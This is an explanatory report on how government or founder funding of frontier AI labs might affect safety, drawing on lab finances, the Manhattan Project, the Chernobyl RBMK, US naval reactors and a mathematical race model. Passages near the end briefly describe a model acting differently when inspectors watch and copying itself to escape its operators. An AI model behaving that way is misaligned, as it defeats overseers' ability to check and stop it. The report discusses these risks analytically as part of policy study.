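# How AI safety would change if states and committed founders, not markets, paid for frontier AI

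## Who pays for frontier AI now, and what a change of payer could alter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. These models write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that build them, usually called labs, have improved them largely by scaling, which means spending more on computing power, data and training. During training, a model's internal settings adjust to vast numbers of examples, which takes warehouses of specialised chips.

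Scaling makes the pace of AI progress depend on how much someone is willing to pay. At present, investors, cloud-computing companies and customers pay, and nearly all of them expect a return. If that return faded, governments, armed forces or founders with a mission might keep paying, and some of the people who now have influence over the labs might lose it. This scenario is hypothetical, because the return grew over 2026.

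### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to see because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest listing on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027.

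| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Annualised revenue | about $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September | about $132 billion | over $130 billion |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | about $895 billion, half of it by the end of 2030 | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |

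Anthropic's column is based on its stock-market filings, as summarised by The Tech Portal, Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). OpenAI's column is less firmly sourced. It relies on press accounts of an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relayed, and on company statements and unnamed insiders in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

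Annualised revenue figures need particular caution because they extrapolate a short period's sales to a full year, and each company calculates them differently. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) noted that the figure OpenAI gave in October, about $50 billion, was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to iXBT's Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, part of its lead over OpenAI comes from this accounting difference.

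The two labs also rely on different payers. At Anthropic, customers now cover most of the cost of scaling as well as the cost of serving them. They paid the company $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its computing bill was nearly $9 billion, of which $2.4 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least $5.9 billion of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Investors' money is mostly unspent. A blogger, thezvi, pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion of it. Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months consists mostly of an accounting charge. Investors hold notes that convert into shares, and when the shares rose in value, accounting rules required the company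 to record the rise as a loss.

OpenAI depends far more on its investors. In the third quarter it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it took in. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cited a projection that the company would burn $45 billion in cash over 2026. At that rate its reserves would last about three years, but its computing commitments suggest the rate will rise.

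Cloud companies both invest in Anthropic and sell to it. Amazon has put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, with more promised. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Both companies also resell Claude and build models that compete with it. Lenders contribute through special-purpose companies that borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The first such deal raised $35 billion.

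Governments pay for little of frontier AI now. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

Commercial money is plentiful. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of the same months of 2025, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year. The one conspicuous sign of slowing growth is at OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was flat in October and November, nearly 20% below its plan. Insiders blamed a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence that returns are fading, especially since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone.

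### How the payer could change

A fall in revenue would hurt the labs quickly because they have committed to costs years ahead, while their customers have made no matching commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out this mismatch. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September, against revenue running at about $81 billion a year. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, observed that five customers supply roughly a quarter of that revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging the growth rate by a single year could bankrupt a company in his position. But a collapse in revenue would not by itself produce a new payer, because a struggling lab might train less or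 a cloud company might buy it.

Government purchasing is a less drastic route, in which the lab stays private and the state becomes a large customer, perhaps the largest. These purchases would have to grow enormously to cover the cost of scaling, but they could shape a lab's priorities well before then.

The state could also compel AI companies to act, or own them in whole or in part. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests. President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading labs, and his administration already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Some writers want a single public AI project.

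A lab can also be conviction-funded, meaning that its founder or backers pay because they believe in the goal and do not need early profit. Anthropic partly fits this description. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Voting control lets the founders accept lower profits, but it does not pay for chips. If the cash ran out, they would still have to find a very wealthy backer who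 shared their conviction.

### Control without ownership

A government can direct a lab without owning it. A gradual build-up of such control is usually called soft nationalisation, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides the American version into stages. In the first, visibility, labs report on their models and computing clusters, and government testers examine the models. In the second, conditional permission, officials have a say over who may use a model, whether a lab may release it and how the lab guards its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). The third, operational integration, involves secret development streams, military dependence on the product and government priority over chips and power. Formal seizure would go further, and the article predicts it only after a crisis or after the milder measures fail.

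The US government already has some influence over the release of frontier models. An executive order of 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which labs give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, but it rejected any licence requirement. In June the Commerce Department went further and imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply, and the department later lifted the restrictions. The government had stopped the sale of Anthropic's best products while supplying less than a hundredth of its revenue. A government can therefore gain control over a lab long before it becomes a major funder, and some effects that people expect from a change of payer may not require one.

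The same article lists four events that could push Washington towards tighter control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. It also lists obstacles to outright seizure, including compensation, liability and constitutional law. Those obstacles would matter less to a more frightened government, and one that believed the technology would decide the next war would probably find a way round most of them.

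China's government has less need to seize private labs because it can already steer them through registration rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels. A takeover could also drive off the researchers who make those labs useful.

### What could go wrong, and who can object

Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot correct or stop them. Operators can often notice a misbehaving model and retrain it or switch it off, so poor alignment alone does not amount to loss of control. Alignment also does not protect against an operator with bad intentions. A change of payer bears on both alignment and loss of control because it can alter whose intentions a model serves and how carefully anyone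 checks it. Anthropic itself has warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A safety lever is any means of making a developer reduce risk. Several groups can use one on a commercial lab today, though the law determines how much each can do.

- Investors can sell their shares or refuse the next round of funding, although Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders.
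- Customers can take their business to a rival if a model proves unsafe or unreliable.
- Staff can object, resign or speak out, and a lab cannot easily replace its best researchers.
- Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can find problems that the developer missed, so long as the developer gives them access.
- Journalists can publish what a lab would have preferred to keep quiet.
- Courts can award damages or order a change of conduct, and a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.
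- Regulators can demand documents, restrict products and open investigations, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done across the industry.

### Five things that might change

The most obvious consequence of a payer who does not sell to the public is more secrecy. Commercial labs publish safety frameworks (their own rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and how to respond to them) and system cards (reports on tests and known risks that accompany a new model). Companies that sell shares must disclose still more. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A lab with no customers to reassure and no shares to sell could keep such things to itself, and other labs would then repeat its mistakes. But openness also gives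 rivals and criminals useful methods. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's skill at hacking, and a lab funded by a grant or a founder's fortune is under less pressure to release anything.

Formal classification is stricter than ordinary secrecy because the law restricts the information to people who have a security clearance and need to know it. Staff who disclose it can go to prison. Classified programmes also tend to be compartmentalised, so each person sees only the part of the work their task requires, and an engineer who would have recognised a fault may never see it. But vetted staff and guarded buildings make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal a model and run it without safeguards. Classification can also give some outsiders more access. A company may show cleared government testers details that it would never publish, since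 the testers cannot pass them on to a competitor.

Outside scrutiny comes from people who do not answer to the developer: evaluators, auditors, courts, legislators, the press and researchers. If a ministry both paid for a model and judged its safety, its officials would have reason to overlook bad news about their own project. But scrutiny of commercial labs is patchy, and much of it depends on their consent. A state could give inspectors the power to enter its own laboratory and halt work, and they could act without asking a company's permission or worrying about its share price.

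Military objectives would change what developers ask of the models. Armed forces may want models that aren't trained to decline certain requests, and that can break into networks, mislead an enemy and act faster than a person can follow. Those skills would also make a system hardest to stop if it turned against its operators. But commanders have a strong interest in weapons that obey, and may pay for more reliability than an office customer would ever ask for. A military model would also have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which has over a billion a week according to PYMNTS, and so fewer people who might misuse it.

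People who see AI development as a race in which a rival's victory would be a disaster will fear delay more than an accident. An article in the Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for blending two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States must keep its lead over China. Beijing then has grounds to read every safety standard as an attempt to shut it out, and both governments tighten their ties with their labs. But companies race as well. Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, and thezvi read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not do so alone. Unlike companies, states can sign treaties and admit each other's inspectors. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. A government that felt secure in its lead could also give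 up part of it to be more cautious.

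## Secret nuclear programmes: the Manhattan Project, the Soviet RBMK reactor and the US Navy's reactors

Nuclear energy offers the longest record of what happens when a state pays for a dangerous technology and keeps it secret. Governments funded the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, the Soviet RBMK power reactor and the reactors that drive US Navy ships, and kept them largely closed to outsiders. Their safety records differ enormously. An RBMK exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, more than two years after engineers had found the fault that probably triggered the accident. The US Navy has reported no reactor accidents in over seventy years.

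### Compartmentalisation in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. At its height the project employed about 125,000 people, and few of them knew they were helping to build a bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned knobs on control panels to keep needles within a marked range. Nobody told them that their machines were separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.

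Groves's rule created a safety hazard by keeping the physics from people who needed it. Managers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium, so a much smaller quantity in a wet solution can start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, noticed the danger on a visit. Richard Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, which meant breaking the rule. By his later account, he had to insist that the plant could not be safe unless its engineers understood how neutrons behave. The engineers then redesigned the process.

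Inside Los Alamos, scientists could talk across departments because the director, Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to allow it. Oppenheimer also held a weekly meeting where they discussed the whole problem. Groves disliked this openness, with some reason, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with wide access at Los Alamos, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

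In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller told a small group of physicists in Berkeley that an atomic explosion might become hot enough to make the nitrogen in air fuse. The heat from each fusion could cause more fusion, and the fire might spread round the planet. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found reasons to doubt it. Oppenheimer still thought it serious enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research. Compton later said, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

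Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared two rates. A burning region of air gains energy as nitrogen nuclei fuse, and it loses energy as fast-moving electrons swerve past nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. For each nitrogen nucleus, the rate of gain is

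½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, σ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which they meet, and the brackets mean an average over all the collisions. The last figure is the energy from one fusion, in millions of electronvolts. Physicists use the same unit for temperature, and 10 MeV is about a hundred billion degrees.

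Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen hitting nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, which gave a target area about sixteen times the largest measured for neutrons hitting nitrogen. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, reached its minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV. A fission bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

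In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314, a member of the website Physics Forums, Bethe said that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less certain in their report, which they finished in 1946, the year after the first test. They ended it by noting the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments behind it, and they called for further work.

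The calculation that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was careful and almost certainly right, though the people who did it disagreed at first. But everyone who saw it worked for the project, and no one outside could question what risk was acceptable or refuse it. Oppenheimer, Groves and their superiors up to the president could have stopped the test of 16 July 1945, but they all wanted the bomb. Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have halted the work if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later disputed that anyone had worked out such a figure. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, knew the arguments, but when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the air had caught fire.

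A later test showed how such a calculation can fail. In March 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. It released fifteen million, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, a common form of lithium, would play almost no part in the reaction. Fallout sickened people on nearby Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Bravo designers were as able as the scientists who had worked on the ignition problem, but they made a convenient assumption about lithium-7, whereas Konopinski's group had assumed the worst about a quantity they did not know.

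### What became of the objectors

Several scientists in the project objected to using the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired a committee that urged the government in June 1945 to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Compton forwarded the committee's report to the War Department with a covering note that criticised it. Five days after the report, a panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. There is no record that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, read the Franck Report.

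In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures from the Chicago staff on a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad, and the petition almost certainly did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

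Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt, he asked to go home to Britain. The authorities let him leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. Security officers had meanwhile compiled a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union.

All these people were objecting to a decision about war, so their treatment is only indirect evidence of how the project would have handled a warning about an accident. Feynman's trip to Oak Ridge suggests that the project welcomed technical warnings, which helped it build the bomb. An objection to the purpose of the work had to go through the men responsible for that purpose, and the secrecy rules closed every other route. Staff had no inspector general or congressional committee to turn to, as some cleared staff do now.

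### One agency to promote and to regulate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories to the new, civilian Atomic Energy Commission. At first the commission owned nearly everything nuclear in the United States and supervised itself. A second act, in 1954, let private companies build reactors. It required the commission to encourage the new industry while also licensing it and protecting the public, which critics came to call a dual mandate.

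The commission's two duties conflicted. In the mid-1960s scientists at the Brookhaven laboratory estimated for the commission that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the estimate, which became public only in 1973. Around 1971 engineers in Idaho tested a small model of the emergency system meant to flood a reactor's core if a pipe breaks, and most of the water ran out through the break before it reached the core. At public hearings that began the next year, some of the commission's own laboratory staff testified that they doubted its standards for such systems. By then the commission was licensing reactors quickly, and its critics argued that it could not judge a hazard fairly when a harsh judgement would slow its own programme.

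In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because of doubts about its dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon and Congress also wanted a single agency for research into all kinds of energy. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and another agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

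The split changed little in the secret half of the business, where the factories that made nuclear weapons stayed under the department that needed the weapons. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency arrived with a search warrant at one of these factories, Rocky Flats in Colorado. The contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. By the time of the search, an independent regulator had overseen civil reactors for fourteen years, but no comparable body oversaw the weapons factories, and neighbours and journalists could learn little about what went on inside.

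The 1946 act also made a whole subject secret. Its category of "Restricted Data" covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them and the use of that material for energy, unless the government has released it. The category applies no matter who produces the information or whether public money paid for it, so lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from interviews and public sources. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional. A similar rule for AI would bind a university researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a model, even one who had never signed a secrecy agreement.

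### The RBMK

The RBMK generated civilian electricity, but the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, oversaw its design. The Ministry of Power ran most of the finished stations. The fullest account of what the designers knew is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. Much of its detail comes from a 1991 investigation by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which the report reprints.

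A reactor's reactivity measures whether its chain reaction is growing or dying away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and water carries off the heat and absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, reactivity can rise, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing the rest. The extra power then boils more water, which can raise reactivity further.

Engineers measure reactivity against β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay and make a reactor slow enough to control. Once reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without these neutrons, in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that if a pipe burst and the core lost its water, reactivity would rise by about 2β and then drop below zero, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations, the first in 1980, gave a rise of 5β and no shutdown. Measurements had suggested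 the same problem since the first RBMK started near Leningrad in 1973. The effect of steam on reactivity there went from slightly negative with fresh fuel to about +5β once the fuel had burned for a long time. The design was prone to this because its creators wanted as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

The RBMK's control rods made things worse. A control rod absorbs neutrons, and operators lower it to reduce power. An RBMK rod had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower part of the core rose before it fell. Full insertion took 18 seconds. If the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods, an emergency shutdown could add reactivity for the first eight seconds.

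Physicists saw this happen in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina station in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own fourth reactor. The scientists in overall charge of the reactor type called the effect extremely dangerous. The chief design engineer told the other stations that he intended to limit how many rods an operator could fully withdraw, but no limit followed, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

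There had been earlier warnings. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at the first Leningrad reactor and radioactive material escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A commission of the responsible ministry examined the reactor's characteristics and in 1976 recommended a faster emergency shutdown system, which still did not exist ten years later. In 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's first reactor. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really gone wrong at Leningrad.

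The operators also did not know why one of their rules required a minimum number of control rods, or their equivalent, to remain in the core. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and no one had told them that below the minimum the emergency shutdown might not work. They had no gauge showing the current number, which a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate.

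In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor was testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero. The crew withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, but reached only 200 megawatts, well short of the planned 700. As the pumps slowed, more water turned to steam. Someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, though investigators have never settled why, and the falling control rods probably triggered the final power surge. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the accident killed 30 operators and firefighters, and some 350,000 people had to leave their homes.

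Soviet officials presented their account in Vienna that August. They conceded that the design had weaknesses, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but put most of the blame on the crew. The agency's advisers, whom nobody had told about the rods, largely accepted this in their first report. Within six weeks of the accident, the Soviet authorities had announced changes to all the other RBMKs, including keeping more rods in the core and lowering the raised ones by 1.2 metres. Shteynberg's commission remarked that such measures were inconsistent with blaming the crew alone.

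Secrecy was only part of the cause of the Chernobyl disaster. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, calls the disaster "a direct consequence of Cold War isolation", which goes further than the evidence in INSAG-7. That report also describes poor computer models, pressure to produce electricity and a regulator that, until 1984, was a division of the ministry responsible for the design. It still judges some of the crew's decisions to be badly wrong. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report got some of the physics wrong. He had an obvious interest, but INSAG-7 itself acknowledges that the exact trigger remains uncertain. Secrecy and poor communication kept the known faults from the operators, who might otherwise have stopped the test that night.

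Secrecy may also have bred false confidence. Scientists from the institute that oversaw the RBMK later wrote that years of accident-free military reactors had convinced Soviet engineers that good instructions were enough to guarantee safety. But the state had hidden accidents with military reactors during those years. In 1961 the reactor of the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight men who repaired it died of radiation within weeks. In August 1985 an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine, near Vladivostok, killed ten.

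### The US Navy

The US Navy's reactor programme has the same kind of payer and mission but a very different safety record. It operates 97 reactors and reports over 7,600 reactor-years of operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, started the US Navy's reactor programme in 1948 and led it until he retired in 1982. President Reagan then issued an order to preserve the way Rickover had run it. Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reproduces the order in full. One person directs the naval reactor work of both the Navy and the Department of Energy for a term of eight years. The director must have a technical background in naval reactors and needs the president's approval. He writes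 and enforces the safety standards, has a say in choosing and training the crews, and can take a concern straight to either department's secretary. The two secretaries can remove him early only if both agree. A submarine captain or fleet commander in a hurry therefore cannot overrule him, and he will usually still be in office when the effects of his decisions show up. Congress confirmed in December 2025 that the order stays in force until the law changes.

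Training follows Rickover's belief that operators must understand why they do a thing as well as what to do. Recruits spend 24 weeks on physics and engineering at a special school, then another 24 weeks learning on a working reactor. They must qualify on that reactor before they go to sea, and again on their own ship. Officers must pass a headquarters examination, and anyone about to command a nuclear ship takes a further course there. Even so, in 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on tests at a training site in South Carolina, where cheating had gone on for at least seven years before a sailor reported it.

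The design of naval reactors also makes them safer. Water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. Rickover's engineers tried a liquid-metal coolant in one submarine, then went back to water.

Outsiders can check some of this record. The programme publishes yearly reports on radioactive waste, radiation doses and workplace safety, according to NNSA's *Naval Reactors annual reports* (2023), and it has sent summaries to the chairman of the civilian regulator. That regulator has reviewed some naval designs at the Navy's request but does not license the reactors. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments take their own samples around shipyards and harbours, and have found no discernible effect. Researchers at Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins have studied the health of submariners and, most recently, of more than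 370,000 shipyard workers, and found no cancers linked to radiation.

Checks like these would expose a large radioactive release, because the particles travel. In 1986, monitors at a Swedish power station first alerted the West to Chernobyl. The claim that no naval reactor has poisoned a harbour is therefore credible. Outsiders have to rely on the programme's own account of how often there have been near misses, because the details are classified. The safety record also depends on what counts as an accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought it likely that a pipe had burst and that the reactor had then shut itself down, leaving the boat without the power to reach the surface. Because the reactor did what its designers intended, the loss does not count as a reactor accident.

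Even if the US Navy's record of no accidents in 7,600 reactor-years is exact, the true rate could still be as high as about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. This is the usual 95% upper bound, three divided by the number of reactor-years, and it assumes a constant risk. The RBMKs had run for only about a hundred reactor-years when one of them exploded.

### What separates the good record from the bad ones

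| | Manhattan Project | Soviet RBMK | US Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged safety | Its own physicists and officers | A regulator inside the responsible ministry until 1984 | Its own director |
| What operators knew | Very little, except at Los Alamos | The rules, without the reasons for some of them | The rules and the physics |
| Pressure to cut corners | The war | Electricity targets and fuel costs | Naval operations, which the director can resist |
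| Checks by outsiders | None | None with real power | Environmental and health surveys, foreign ports |

All three programmes judged their own safety, so self-regulation alone cannot explain what went wrong. This complicates the lesson Congress drew in 1974, that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. The naval director builds, runs and regulates the Navy's reactors. One possible reason this works is that the Navy does not sell electricity, and a safer reactor makes a better warship, since reactor damage could endanger the crew and disable the ship. At a power station, it is easier to trade safety for output.

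The programmes differ more clearly in how much they told their operators. The US Navy keeps its reactor designs secret from the world but tells its own crews a great deal, whereas the Soviet system kept secrets from its crews too. At Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's compartmentalisation caused the same kind of trouble on a smaller scale, but someone noticed in time.

Foreign governments also have some influence over the US Navy. Its nuclear ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and territories, and the programme says it understood from the start that acceptance abroad would depend on safety. A host can refuse entry, as New Zealand has done by law since 1987. A serious accident could close many more harbours, so the Navy has a reason to be careful even without customers, whereas the Soviet power ministry faced no similar pressure.

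Nationality does not explain why the US Navy's reactors had a better safety record than the Soviet RBMK. In January 1961 three men died at SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho that the US Army was developing for remote bases, after one of them raised the central control rod too far by hand. The design allowed a single rod to start the chain reaction, and operators had reported rods sticking for weeks beforehand. The Army and the Navy worked for the same government, under the same Atomic Energy Commission and secrecy laws, but the Navy's programme had Rickover, who concentrated responsibility in one technically competent office and kept it there for decades. It is hard to know how much of the Navy's record depends on his habits, although it has lasted for more than forty years since he left.

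### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Advocates of a single government AI project often invoke the Manhattan Project, and someone could as easily propose one modelled on Rickover's naval reactor programme. Either would involve a much less understood technology. Konopinski could put an upper limit on the danger of a bomb igniting the atmosphere because he knew how fast hot air loses energy and could assume the worst about everything else. Researchers have no comparable equation for a frontier model, and they cannot calculate from its weights what it would do with more computing power or new tools.

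Reactors also fail in a limited number of ways that engineers have catalogued, and the Navy has refined one basic design since the 1950s. AI labs replace their best models within months, and each new model can do things its predecessor could not. Operators can be trained to understand the reasons behind their instructions only if somebody knows those reasons. A model, unlike a reactor, might also behave differently when an inspector is in the room, which is why the definition of alignment includes how it acts when nobody is watching. A runaway reactor destroys the conditions for its own chain reaction, as Chernobyl's did within seconds, while a model that escaped its operators could copy itself to other machines.

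The RBMK is probably the closest of the three to AI, because its designers did not fully understand it. Good three-dimensional models of its core arrived only shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and the designers learned how the reactor behaved from incidents during operation. They could have learned enough from those incidents if the people who saw them had been free to tell the people who needed to know.

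## A model of a race: how hostility between rivals cuts safety

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and a government that paid for frontier AI could fear a rival in the same way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short mathematical model of how such fear affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The teams could be companies or states. How much risk they take depends largely on how much each would mind losing.

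Each team has a capability c, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Whatever precautions the other teams took, that AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

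A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's success.

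### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose a leader and a follower know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by skipping precautions.

The follower compares two payoffs. If it undercuts the leader by the smallest possible amount, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e, which averages s(1 − e). Undercutting pays when

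s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it sets s at Δ/e. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution and sets s at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it as a special case of a broader model, and finds that the follower sets its safety level at (1 − e) times the leader's. The two then have equal scores, so the leader would lose the race if it took any extra precaution.

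With a lead of 0.2, the numbers are as follows.

| Hostility e | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | none |

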